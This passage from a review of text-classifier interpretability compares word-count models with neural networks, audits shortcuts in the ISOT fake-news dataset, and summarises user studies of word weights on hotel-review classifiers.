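Benchmarks usually take training and test texts from the same collection. Bommarito also trained a linear classifier with the full, uncompressed TF-IDF table on the machine-written documents and tested it on Project Gutenberg passages. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.880 to 0.319. The passages are harder, but a classifier trained on other Gutenberg passages scored 0.510, so about a third of the loss came from the change of collection. He did not repeat the test with a fine-tuned network, so the result doesn't show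 whether embeddings would have done better.

The Polish safety classifier *Baszta* detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The fine-tuned network outscored TF-IDF with logistic regression by about four points on validation texts and three on the outside test, where both scored below 0.5. The outside test consisted of 520 requests to a chatbot for something harmful, often phrased as commands, whereas most of the training texts were statements. Pretraining did little to help the network handle this change in style.

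The network scored much better on the outside prompts after the developers adjusted how high a probability must be before a text gets a label. They set the new thresholds using 172 of the prompts, and the network then scored 0.699 on the other 348. Before the adjustment, it had ranked the prompts fairly well but given harmful ones probabilities that were too low. The developers did not report the same adjustment for logistic regression, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to the network. The new thresholds would also be useless in practice because 97% of the prompts are about crime, and the adjusted classifier labels every harmless text as crime.

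Even among networks, the validation score predicted the outside score poorly. When the developers averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using one summary vector, the validation score rose from 0.911 to 0.914, but the adjusted outside score fell from 0.699 to 0.606. Of the three training recipes they compared this way, the one with the best validation score did worst on the outside prompts. A network's four-point validation lead over word counts is therefore weak evidence about how the two would compare on new kinds of text.

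The word-count classifier in *Baszta* is also less readable than its name suggests, because it uses all strings of three to five characters as well as words and two-word sequences. These strings help with misspellings and disguised swear words, but they can also match inside unrelated words, as "her" does in "where".

### The cost of running a classifier

A classifier is trained once but may have to label millions of texts, so its labeling speed matters. Bommarito measured the speed of several methods on the subject task. At those speeds, TF-IDF with logistic regression would label a million documents in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. The best embedding model would take 2.3 hours on a graphics card, and GPT-5.6-luna would take about 30 hours over the internet. These figures are rough because they come from single runs on different hardware, and the embedding model read only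 the first 512 tokens of each document. Still, the differences are large enough to matter to a library with a small budget.

In these comparisons, models that need little compute are often also easy to read, but these are separate advantages. For example, fastText with hashed n-grams is fast but hard to read. A small neural network may also need little enough compute for most purposes, in which case saving compute is no reason to prefer word counts.

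### How many weights there are to read

Macro-F1 doesn't measure whether a person could use a classifier's weights, or how many there are. With more than two classes, a linear classifier typically has one weight per word for each class. Gomes and colleagues list 97,401 features for 20 Newsgroups, which makes almost two million weights across its 20 classes. TREC's 3,032 features and six classes make about 18,000. Word counts therefore come closest to LLaMA 3.1 on 20 Newsgroups, where the table of weights is very large, and fall furthest behind on TREC, where it is fairly small. Classifying a ten-word question involves at most 60 weights, while classifying a newsgroup post with 150 different words involves 3,000.

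Some tasks need far fewer weights. The SVM for health texts used 1,000 words and four classes, so it had 4,000 weights. Seidlmayer and colleagues prefer it to BioBERT partly because they consider it easier to explain to users, but they didn't test this with users.

In *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016) built one classifier to find web pages about health and another to find pages about music. They wrote lists of related words, such as "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", and gave each list a single weight instead of weighting every word separately. In about two hours per task, they made 27 lists for health and 24 for music. Classifiers with these lists were right 96.5% of the time on health and 97.2% on music. Classifiers using word counts were right 97.5% and 97.7% of the time, but used about 7,000 weights even after the researchers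 had removed the unnecessary ones.

A loss of one point or less is more significant than it looks, because only 4.3% of the pages were about health and a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right 95.7% of the time. Word counts removed about 41% of that classifier's errors, while the lists removed only 18%. On music, the lists came closer to word counts, removing 34% of the errors compared with 46%.

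The researchers then improved the lists by using a program to determine from the neighbouring words whether a word belongs. For example, "may" now counts as a month in "on 24 may" but not in "may or may not". Accuracy rose to 97.3% on health and 97.4% on music. The new lists were also better than word counts at ranking relevant pages above irrelevant ones. But they share a drawback with the compression dictionary. A feature can now switch on for a word that isn't in its list if the surrounding words are similar enough, so someone who reads the list of instruments can no longer tell exactly which words the classifier counted. Jandot and colleagues left for later work the question of whether people understand such features better than ordinary word counts.

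## Audit of what classifiers learn from a fake-news dataset

Researchers usually support the claim that a text classifier is interpretable by listing its strongest features. Wan and colleagues do this for four of their six datasets. The table shows some of the atoms they list for two of these datasets, one of text-message spam and one of fake and real news. Their compression dictionary beat all nine competing methods only on the news dataset.

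| Dataset | "Positive" atoms | "Negative" atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam messages | I, my, go, so, here, thing | FREE, claim!, call, mobile, your, digits |
| Fake and real news | in, of, to, with, say, president | IN, Of, To, VIDEO, ID, Hi |

"Positive" evidently means legitimate messages in the first row and real news in the second. The spam list is easy to understand because "FREE", "claim!" and digits suggest prize offers with a number to call, while "I" and "my" suggest people writing to friends.

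The news list is more puzzling, because "in" counts as a sign of real news and "IN" as a sign of fake news. Wan and colleagues present this contrast as an example of the method's "nuanced sensitivity to contextual variations". "ID" is probably a fragment of "VIDEO", and "Hi" may be the start of "Hillary". The lists omit the weights, and Wan and colleagues didn't test what readers infer from them.

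### Capital letters in headlines

The news dataset, also called ISOT, pairs 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection* (Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2021) includes some of its headlines. "Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches" is from Reuters and capitalises only the first word and the names. "Pope Francis Demands Christians Apologize For Marginalizing LGBT People" is from the fake class and capitalises every word. If these are typical, "Of" and "To" indicate a website's headline style and "of" and "to" indicate Reuters style, regardless of whether the story is true.

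Wan and colleagues don't say whether they used the headlines or the articles, but headlines are more likely. They describe the texts as having no more than 20 words, while the articles average about 415. Nearly all articles that long, real or fake, would contain "to", "in" and "of", so their formula would give these words a score close to zero. It would give one of the highest scores to "(Reuters)", which occurs in almost all the real articles and hardly any fake ones, but "(Reuters)" isn't on the list.

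Capital letters could also explain the dictionary's lead, which was only about one percentage point. Wan and colleagues kept upper and lower case distinct, whereas many text programs convert everything to lower case first. If the competing methods did so, the dictionary had information that they lacked.

Szczepański and colleagues converted the headlines to lower case before training a classifier on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The classifier labelled 98% of the test headlines correctly. It got the two headlines quoted above wrong, although a simple rule about capitals would have got both right. To explain the mistakes, the researchers used LIME and Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always keep the label the same when the other words change. For the Trump headline, LIME gave the largest weights to "and" and "Obama", and Anchors picked the same two words. The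 researchers concluded that names that often appear in fake stories can influence the network. They didn't discuss the publishers' headline styles.

*Fake News Theories* (2026) uses features with psychological names. One of them, the "scarcity principle", matters more on this dataset than on two others. The paper interprets this as a sign of more urgent rhetoric, but differences in house style could produce the same result. None of these three teams reported that the publishers write differently, although they had readable atoms, post-hoc explanations or named features to work from.

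### Three leaks

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what the task is about. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Yuvraj Verma used TF-IDF and linear classifiers to look for shortcuts in ISOT. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.9905 for the "fake" class, even after he removed the three leaks described here. Neural networks also score close to 1, and *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) cites accuracies above 99% for BERT-type models.

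The first leak is the subject field that comes with each article. Real articles have only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". A classifier given only the subject reached an F1 of 1.000. *FakeSwarm* (2023) had called this field useless for telling the classes apart, claiming that their subjects overlapped.

The second leak is the tag "(Reuters)", which occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. *FakeSwarm* does identify this leak and removes the tag.

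The third is duplication. When Verma divided the articles at random without removing duplicates, 19.4% of the test texts also appeared word for word in the training set, so a classifier could get these right by memorising them.

Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935 when given titles and article texts but no subject field. Also removing the duplicates and the Reuters tag lowered it by only 1.2 points, to 0.9814, but this almost tripled the distance from a perfect score. Even with all three leaks removed, the classifier scored far higher than one would expect if it had to judge truth from the text alone.

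Researchers have found shortcuts in many other datasets. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and classifiers that see only the second do much better than chance. Verma's test with the subject field uses the same idea. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes widely used datasets whose shortcuts were recognized only later, including lung images for detecting COVID-19.

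Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, looked for shortcuts in dozens of misinformation datasets. They trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each, excluding stop words, and flagged twelve datasets where this worked suspiciously well, including ISOT. In another of the twelve, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled "false". ISOT also failed a second check, in which the classifier saw only each article's date.

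### Deleting the heaviest words

Verma next tested whether the remaining accuracy depended on a few telltale words. He ranked single words by the absolute value of their logistic regression weights and deleted the top-ranked ones from the vocabulary, along with every two-word atom that contained them.

| Words deleted | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
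| F1 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

The classifier kept most of its accuracy without its 1,000 most heavily weighted words. A list of the top 20 therefore leaves out most of the evidence that separates the classes. Many small weights can together outweigh one large one. For example, if "said" contributes 1.0 to an article's score and 60 other words contribute 0.05 each, those 60 contribute 3.0 in total. An average article in the training set contains 190 of the 50,000 features.

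Other tests supported the same conclusion. Training on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, was enough for an F1 of 0.933. Reducing the dictionary from 50,000 atoms to 5,000 slightly improved the score.

Still, the 1,000 words did matter, because deleting them roughly quadrupled the gap to a perfect score. Deleting them also presumably meant training a new classifier on the remaining words. If so, the test measures how well those words can substitute for the deleted ones, not how much the original classifier relied on its most heavily weighted words. Adding up the deleted words' contributions to each article's score would measure that reliance, and is easy with a linear classifier, but Verma doesn't report it.

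The most heavily weighted words were still informative. The first 20 that Verma deleted include "said", "washington" and four weekdays, typical of agency reports, and "video", "watch", "featured", "image" and "getty", typical of web pages with embedded videos and photo credits. An editor seeing these words might well guess that the classifier separates Reuters from websites. A short list can therefore reveal a shortcut even if it contains only a small part of the evidence. But deleting the listed words doesn't remove the shortcut, because the rest of the vocabulary also differs between the publishers.

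This list also can't show what Wan and colleagues' list shows about "of" and "Of", because Verma converted the text to lower case and removed stop words. A person can learn from a list of weights only about features the program kept when it prepared the text.

### An older deletion test

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, used a similar deletion test called Unmasking, which other researchers had invented to check whether two texts have the same author. A program trains a linear classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the most useful features, and repeats. The faster the classifier gets worse, the more similar the two styles are, because fewer features distinguish them.

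By this standard, the slow decline on ISOT suggests that Reuters and the flagged websites have very different styles. The comparison is loose, because Unmasking normally uses only the 250 most frequent words, whereas Verma started with 50,000 features.

Potthast and colleagues also tried to detect fake news while controlling for the publisher. Journalists had checked 1,627 articles from nine publishers claim by claim. The researchers trained their classifiers on some publishers and tested them on others, so learning one publisher's style was of little use. They left out the mainstream publishers, which had almost no false stories. The best style-based classifier and the best word-count classifier each had an F1 of 0.46 for fake news, below the 0.56 that labelling every article fake would have given.

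That result appeared in the same year as ISOT. Another early paper, *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), tested readable features such as punctuation, readability scores and word categories. Its classifiers worked within a single dataset, but were right only 56% and 51% of the time when trained on one of its two datasets and tested on the other.

### New topics

ISOT doesn't name the fake articles' publishers, so Verma couldn't repeat the experiment with separate publishers. Instead he trained on some subjects and tested on others. The real articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake articles also came from different subject groups. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807.

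The proportion of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same. When real articles greatly outnumber fake ones, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of fake articles found. The table separates the two changes. The error rates and the 0.973 are calculated from Verma's published results, and the other scores are the ones he reported.

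| Error rates | F1 if 46% are fake | F1 if 12% are fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topics: misses 1.2% of fake articles, flags 0.6% of real ones | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| New topics: misses 5.0% of fake articles, flags 5.5% of real ones | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The changed proportions alone cause a fall of less than two points, and the higher error rates alone cause one of about five. Together they cause a fall of 18 points, because a false-alarm rate almost ten times as high has a much larger effect when real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one. Verma attributes most of the fall to the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold, but it makes little sense to assign most of it to either the proportions or the error rates.

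The higher error rates could be due to a badly placed threshold or to a worse ranking of the articles. Average precision measures only the ranking. To compute it, a program sorts the articles from most to least suspicious, notes at each fake article what share of the articles so far are fake, and averages these shares. For the order fake, real, fake, this gives (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Verma compared the best linear classifier with a fine-tuned DistilBERT on the same articles, and also tested both on articles published later than the training texts.

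| Test articles | Share that is fake | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 46% | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles | 11% | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |
| New topics | 12% | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

The linear classifier lost 5.2 points on new topics compared with the random selection, and DistilBERT lost 12.9. Average precision depends on the class proportions, although Verma treats it as unaffected by them. A random ranking scores about 0.46 when 46% of the articles are fake and 0.12 when 12% are. The later articles offer a fairer comparison because they have nearly the same share of fake articles as the test on new topics. Compared with them, the linear classifier lost 4.9 points and DistilBERT still lost 12.9, so the class proportions do not explain the decline in ranking.

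DistilBERT's threshold failed even more badly than its ranking. At the standard threshold, it flagged about three quarters of the real articles on new topics as fake, and its F1 was 0.26. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the linear classifier. This problem would not have shown up in normal model selection, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same subjects as the training set. When Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, DistilBERT's average precision varied considerably but was always lower than the linear classifier's.

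Verma concludes that the network learned the publishers' styles more closely than the linear classifier did and lost more accuracy when those styles stopped being useful. But the real articles in the test still came from Reuters, so a network that had learned only Reuters style should have recognised most of them. It may instead have learned features shared by Reuters articles about Washington, which would not help it recognise Reuters articles about world news.

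The two classifiers also differed in their input, which included punctuation and digits for DistilBERT but only letters for the linear classifier. This difference could help explain why DistilBERT did worse, because punctuation can be another shortcut that raises accuracy on familiar subjects but lowers it on new ones. Verma rules this out on the grounds that the extra characters favoured DistilBERT. A fairer test would give every classifier the same text and include more than one kind of neural network. Verma tried only DistilBERT and didn't tune its settings.

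### Transfer to LIAR

Verma then trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. He measured how often each classifier ranked a randomly chosen false statement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Logistic regression did so 54% of the time, the best linear classifier from the earlier tests 56%, and DistilBERT 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling every statement true would be correct 56% of the time, and all the classifiers were less accurate than that.

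A classifier that had learned something useful about truth from full articles could still fail this test, which Verma calls decisive, because LIAR differs from ISOT in more than its sources. LIAR's statements average 18 words, so they contain far less text to judge. Thibault and colleagues also list LIAR among the datasets in which more than a quarter of the claims may be too vague to verify even with a web search. GPT-4, which wasn't trained on ISOT, had an F1 of only 51% on LIAR without a search and 45% with one. The test does show that a score of 0.99 on ISOT is no reason to trust a classifier with political claims.

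A test in *SoK* (2023), a survey of machine learning for misinformation detection, is closer to the original task. The researchers took a neural network that had reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT and gave it 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. They made half the articles in each set false by changing names and figures or negating verbs, while keeping the style. The network classified about 50% of each set correctly. A network that ignored the changes would be expected to do the same, since it would give an article the same label before and after the edit. The published false positive and false negative rates are hard to reconcile with the network's results on the unedited articles, so they don't show whether it preferred Reuters style.

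Verma's linear classifiers could not detect many of these edits. His program deletes all digits, so changing "12 deaths" to "90 deaths" has no effect on the features. It also removes scikit-learn's standard list of stop words, which includes "not". An article that says the minister has resigned and one that says the minister has not resigned can therefore get the same score.

### Auditing a network with a linear model

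Even when the classifier in use is a neural network, a linear model trained on the same data can reveal problems with the data. On ISOT, it shows that a program can score 0.98 without information often needed to judge whether a story is true, so a network's high score on the same test is not evidence that it judges truth. Verma's experiments with linear models took only about 12 minutes on one processor.

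Much of the audit doesn't require readable weights, however. Counting duplicates requires no classifier, and the tests with the subject field, a small training set and new topics would work with any classifier. The weights were used to list the most heavily weighted words and to set the order of deletion in the deletion test. Someone who knew that all the real articles came from one agency could have suspected a difference in style without seeing the weights.

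A linear model reveals much less about what the network has learned. On new topics, Verma's linear classifier flagged 5.5% of the real articles as fake and DistilBERT flagged about three quarters, so an auditor who tested only the linear model would have badly underestimated how often DistilBERT flags real articles. Two models can agree on nearly every familiar case and still use different features, which is also Rudin's objection to approximating COMPAS.

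A dataset can contain shortcuts that a linear model doesn't find. Suppose "exclusive" and "sources" are each equally common in real and fake articles, but real articles always contain both words or neither, while fake ones contain exactly one. A neural network can use this pattern, but a linear classifier that counts single words can't. Auditors therefore also need to test the deployed network, for instance by adding "featured image via Getty Images" to a Reuters report and checking whether the predicted label changes.

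## Experiments with people who read the word weights

The ISOT audit shows what one researcher found using word weights when he already suspected a problem. Experiments with larger groups test whether other people can use the weights too. Most participants have been crowd workers, hired online for short tasks. The experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict or change a classifier's output, judge texts better with the classifier's help, notice its mistakes, and trust it about as much as it deserves.

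Many of these experiments use the same 1,600 hotel reviews. Half are genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and crowd workers who only imagined a stay wrote the other half. People are bad at telling them apart, but a linear classifier that counts single words gets almost nine out of ten right. This makes the reviews useful for testing explanations. With film reviews, a person who knew nothing about the classifier could predict most of its labels by reading the reviews, so a correct prediction would be weak evidence that the explanation helped.

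### Predicting the output

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, trained two classifiers on the hotel reviews: logistic regression with TF-IDF on single words (87.8% accurate) and BERT (89.8% accurate). Each of the 173 participants worked with one classifier for about 90 minutes. For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, which the screen updated after every edit. For the 20 training reviews, some groups also saw an explanation after guessing, such as colours showing each word's weight. Nobody saw an explanation for the 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants had little time to forget what they had learned.

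The weights did not help people guess. Participants who saw the weights of logistic regression guessed its label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. None of the explanations for BERT made a statistically significant difference either. Someone who ignored the classifier might have done as well. If a person can recognise fake reviews 60% of the time, the estimate Arora and colleagues cite, and makes mistakes independently of the classifier, the person's own opinion would match the label from logistic regression about 58% of the time (0.60 × 0.878 + 0.40 × 0.122).

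Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could experiment. Participants tried an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. But the experiment tested memory more than readability, because the colours appeared only after each guess and nobody could see the weights while guessing. Lipton's strict version of simulatability lets a person use the whole model, and anyone with the table of weights and a calculator could have predicted every label. The 54.5% result shows that people don't learn a classifier's thousands of weights from 20 examples.

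In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues let people see the weights while guessing, though their linear models predicted the prices of New York apartments instead of classifying text. One model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for almost all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

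In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also has people predict outputs while they look at an explanation, but for time series. None of the hotel-review experiments described here had people predict outputs while they looked at word weights.

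If eight weights are too many for people to combine in their heads, they would need a calculator for a hotel review with 100 different words. Each word weight is somewhat easier to use, though, because features that are either on or off only require addition, whereas a price model requires multiplying each weight by a quantity such as the floor area. People might therefore still manage a very small dictionary. Wan and colleagues built a spam classifier with 23 strings, of which a short message would probably contain only a few, but they didn't test it on people.

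Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a second model, rather than people, predict the first model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps the second model do this, and cites earlier evidence that this measure correlates with people's ratings of how useful explanations are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model in this role can ignore the explanation and classify the text itself, which would often give the same label as an accurate classifier. One of the paper's prompts therefore asks for the label that the other classifier assigned, even where the language model disagrees. People can also classify the text themselves, which is why the hotel reviews are a better test than film reviews.

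### Changing the output

Arora and colleagues consider editing a fairer test than guessing, because a person may know that certain words matter without being able to add up their weights. Participants could rephrase a review or remove incidental details, for instance by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but they weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay. The table gives the percentage of labels they reversed and, for the test phase, the average drop in the classifier's confidence in percentage points.

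| Classifier | Explanation in training | Reversed, training | Reversed, test | Confidence reduction, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | none | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | its word weights | 36.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT | none | 15.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT | weights of a linear imitation | 32.2 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
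| BERT | the same weights and 40 cue words | 40.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

Participants who could see the logistic regression weights reversed more than four times as many labels as those who could not. After the weights were removed, the difference almost disappeared. The reduction in confidence was still about three points larger for those who had seen the weights, but it is doubtful that this was more than chance. Arora and colleagues report p < 0.05 in their text and p < 0.1 in their table, where the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points. Because that interval includes zero, the weaker claim is more credible. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. These results suggest that word weights are very useful while people can consult them, but that people learn little that lasts from them.

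The two post-hoc methods for BERT did worse. LIME didn't help even while it was on the screen, although participants followed its highlights. When the first edit replaced a word, that word was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of words 67% of the time. Integrated gradients helped only in training. This method adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual review.

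Arora and colleagues got the best results from a linear classifier trained to imitate BERT, using the labels BERT gave to 13,700 additional hotel reviews. The classifier agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. In the training phase, one group of participants saw the classifier's word weights in each review, plus a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. In the test phase, this group reversed 31.6% of BERT's labels, compared with 12.4% for people who saw no explanation.

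Supporters of word features can point out that people learned more about BERT from a list of weighted words than from two popular methods for explaining neural networks. But the result also weakens the case for using a word-count classifier, because people can have the list and keep the network, which was two points more accurate. Participants using the imitation's words reversed BERT's labels more often than other participants reversed logistic regression's labels using its own weights.

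That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the people who worked with logistic regression never got a list of cue words. Without the list, the imitation's weights led to 21.3% reversals, which was not a significant improvement over no explanation at the 5% level. The list may have mattered more than the type of classifier, since 40 words are easier to remember than the colours in 20 reviews. Giving the same kind of list to people who work with logistic regression would test this.

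The imitation also disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight, and a reader can't tell which ones. Rudin raises this objection to all such stand-ins. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know why BERT rejected a particular review than for someone trying to reverse a label, who can use cues that work most of the time and see on the screen whether they worked.

It is also debatable whether an operator should want people to be good at this task. The list of words would help an author of fake reviews reverse a label without changing what the review says about the hotel, but it would also help an honest guest whose review the classifier had blocked.

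### Judging the reviews with the classifier's help

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a linear SVM that was 87% accurate. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

| Help from the classifier | Correct decisions (%) |
| --- | --- |
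| None | 51.1 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in each review, in the same colour whether a word pointed to a genuine or a fake review, so that they wouldn't reveal the classifier's label. Highlights alone improved accuracy only slightly, but adding them to the label improved it by more than ten percentage points, mostly because people followed the label more often. Participants who saw both agreed with the label 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed the classifier that often, regardless of whether it was right, would be correct 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13), which is close to the actual 72.5%. In every version of the experiment,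 participants would have done better on average by always copying the classifier.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed these data with decision theory. They start from the fact that a program computes an explanation from the text and the predicted label. An ideal reader who already makes full use of the text therefore can't learn anything more from the explanation. It can only help real people use information they would otherwise miss, and the most they can gain is

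Δ = R(text) − R(nothing)

where R(text) is the best expected score of someone who uses everything in the text and R(nothing) is the best expected score of someone who ignores it. With equal numbers of genuine and fake reviews, R(nothing) is 50% correct. If the best possible reader could reach 90%, there would be 40 points to gain.

By their estimate, people who had only the predicted label achieved about a fifth of the possible gain, so an explanation had plenty of room to help. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from highlighting anything at all. (Guo and colleagues describe the real highlights as LIME explanations, but Lai and Tan took them from the SVM's weights.)

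Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. No explanation changed accuracy by more than two points, and the explanations contained little useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. The hotel reviews may therefore be a case where explanations help more than usual. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

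### Tutorials and coloured words

People may need to learn what the words mean before highlights can help them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this in three experiments with 480 people each. In the first, participants studied written guidelines, ten example reviews with coloured words, or both, and then judged new reviews without help. About 60% of their decisions were correct. Only two of the five tutorials were significantly better than no tutorial, and carefully selected examples were no better than random ones. Even so, 74% of participants called their tutorial useful, rising to 90% for the one that combined guidelines and examples.

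In the second experiment, everyone had a tutorial and most also had help while judging. Highlighting words in a single colour made no significant difference. Highlighting words that pointed to a genuine review in green and words that pointed to a fake one in red raised accuracy to about 70%. Also telling people the predicted label did not improve accuracy significantly further.

The colours had probably already revealed the label. The ten heaviest words make up much of a linear classifier's score, so the classifier probably labels a review with more red than green as fake. In a similar experiment in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022), one participant used exactly this rule and got at least 8 out of 10 right. A person who counts colours is copying the classifier's answer and may have learned nothing about fake reviews.

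The third experiment compared word weights directly with explanations of a neural network. People made better decisions with green and red highlights from the linear SVM than with highlights from BERT, whether BERT's came from LIME or from its attention weights, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). This result is the best evidence here that people do better with a linear classifier's words than with a post-hoc explanation of a network. The reason may be that people can infer the SVM's label from ten of its words more reliably than they can infer BERT's label from ten words chosen by LIME. If so, an operator could get the same benefit by showing people BERT's label and persuading them to follow it.

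Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested whether more expressive features help by comparing the SVM's single words with patterns such as "nothing" followed within a few words by a positive word. One hundred people judged ten hotel reviews before a tutorial, again after it, and a third time with highlights.

| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial | With highlights | Classifier alone |
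| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single words (SVM) | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Patterns, listed by weight | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| Patterns, grouped by how they interact | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone didn't help any group. The highlights did, but none of the explanations was significantly better than the others. The SVM was more accurate than the pattern classifier and so gave better advice, but its users didn't benefit more.

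### Weights that look wrong

Before their large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students work through the tutorials. All 12 who saw examples with coloured words were confused about why particular words counted as they did, and 7 of them simply memorised words. "Chicago" points to a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Someone who memorises only the word will misjudge other reviews, because one that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago might well be genuine.

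In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words with counterintuitive weights in classifiers of Amazon product reviews. They trained a logistic regression classifier on single words for each of five product categories, and all five had an F1 of at least 0.90. "Problems" counted as favourable because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted as unfavourable in reviews of car products because people mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

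The researchers removed stop words, which may have made "problems" more confusing. Stop lists usually include "no". If theirs did, "no problems" was counted as just "problems", and people reading the weights couldn't see the "no" that explains the favourable weight.

Each of 300 participants judged four words that the researchers had picked because their weights were hard to guess. Participants without help chose the direction of the weight correctly half the time, the same as chance. Others saw a pie chart of how many favourable and unfavourable training reviews contained the word, or 25 reviews of each kind, or typical phrases from both kinds. Some saw the pie chart together with either the reviews or the phrases.

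The pie chart helped people choose the direction, since it practically shows the answer. But it didn't help them describe situations in which a customer would use the word that way. Participants who saw only the phrases or only the reviews were better at this. The two combinations gave the best results overall, though no version made people more confident in their answers. So people need to see how a word is used in the training texts to understand its weight, and a list of weights doesn't show that.

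Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found a related problem with overlapping features. In their example, "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", a pattern for positive words contributes +1.2 because of "better", while a pattern for "nothing" followed by a positive word contributes −0.9. A list sorted by weight puts "better" at the top, although the second pattern cancels most of its effect. On clothing reviews, the listed contributions of phrases had a correlation of 0.53 with crowd workers' opinions about whether the phrases indicated a positive or negative review. Combining the contributions of overlapping patterns raised the correlation to 0.69, but the combined numbers are no longer the classifier's weights.

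### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who saw a model's weights corrected its error less than participants who didn't. They tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their models added $350,000 for each bathroom and therefore predicted far too high a price. The second experiment confirmed the result, which counts against the common argument that people can see when a readable model is about to go wrong.

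Information overload is a likely reason. In a later experiment, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage for participants who were also told that the apartment was unusual. In another, people estimated the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that forming their own opinion first may have made people notice the odd combination of rooms. An interface for text could likewise ask for the reader's own judgement first and flag unusual texts.

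There is much less evidence on how people respond to the mistakes of word-based text classifiers. Lai and Tan compared how often people followed the SVM's label when it was right and when it was wrong. People followed correct labels more often in all five versions, but the difference was significant only for the version that stated an accuracy of 87% and the version with random highlights, not the one with real highlights. The test was weak because the average participant saw only two or three wrong labels among 20 reviews.

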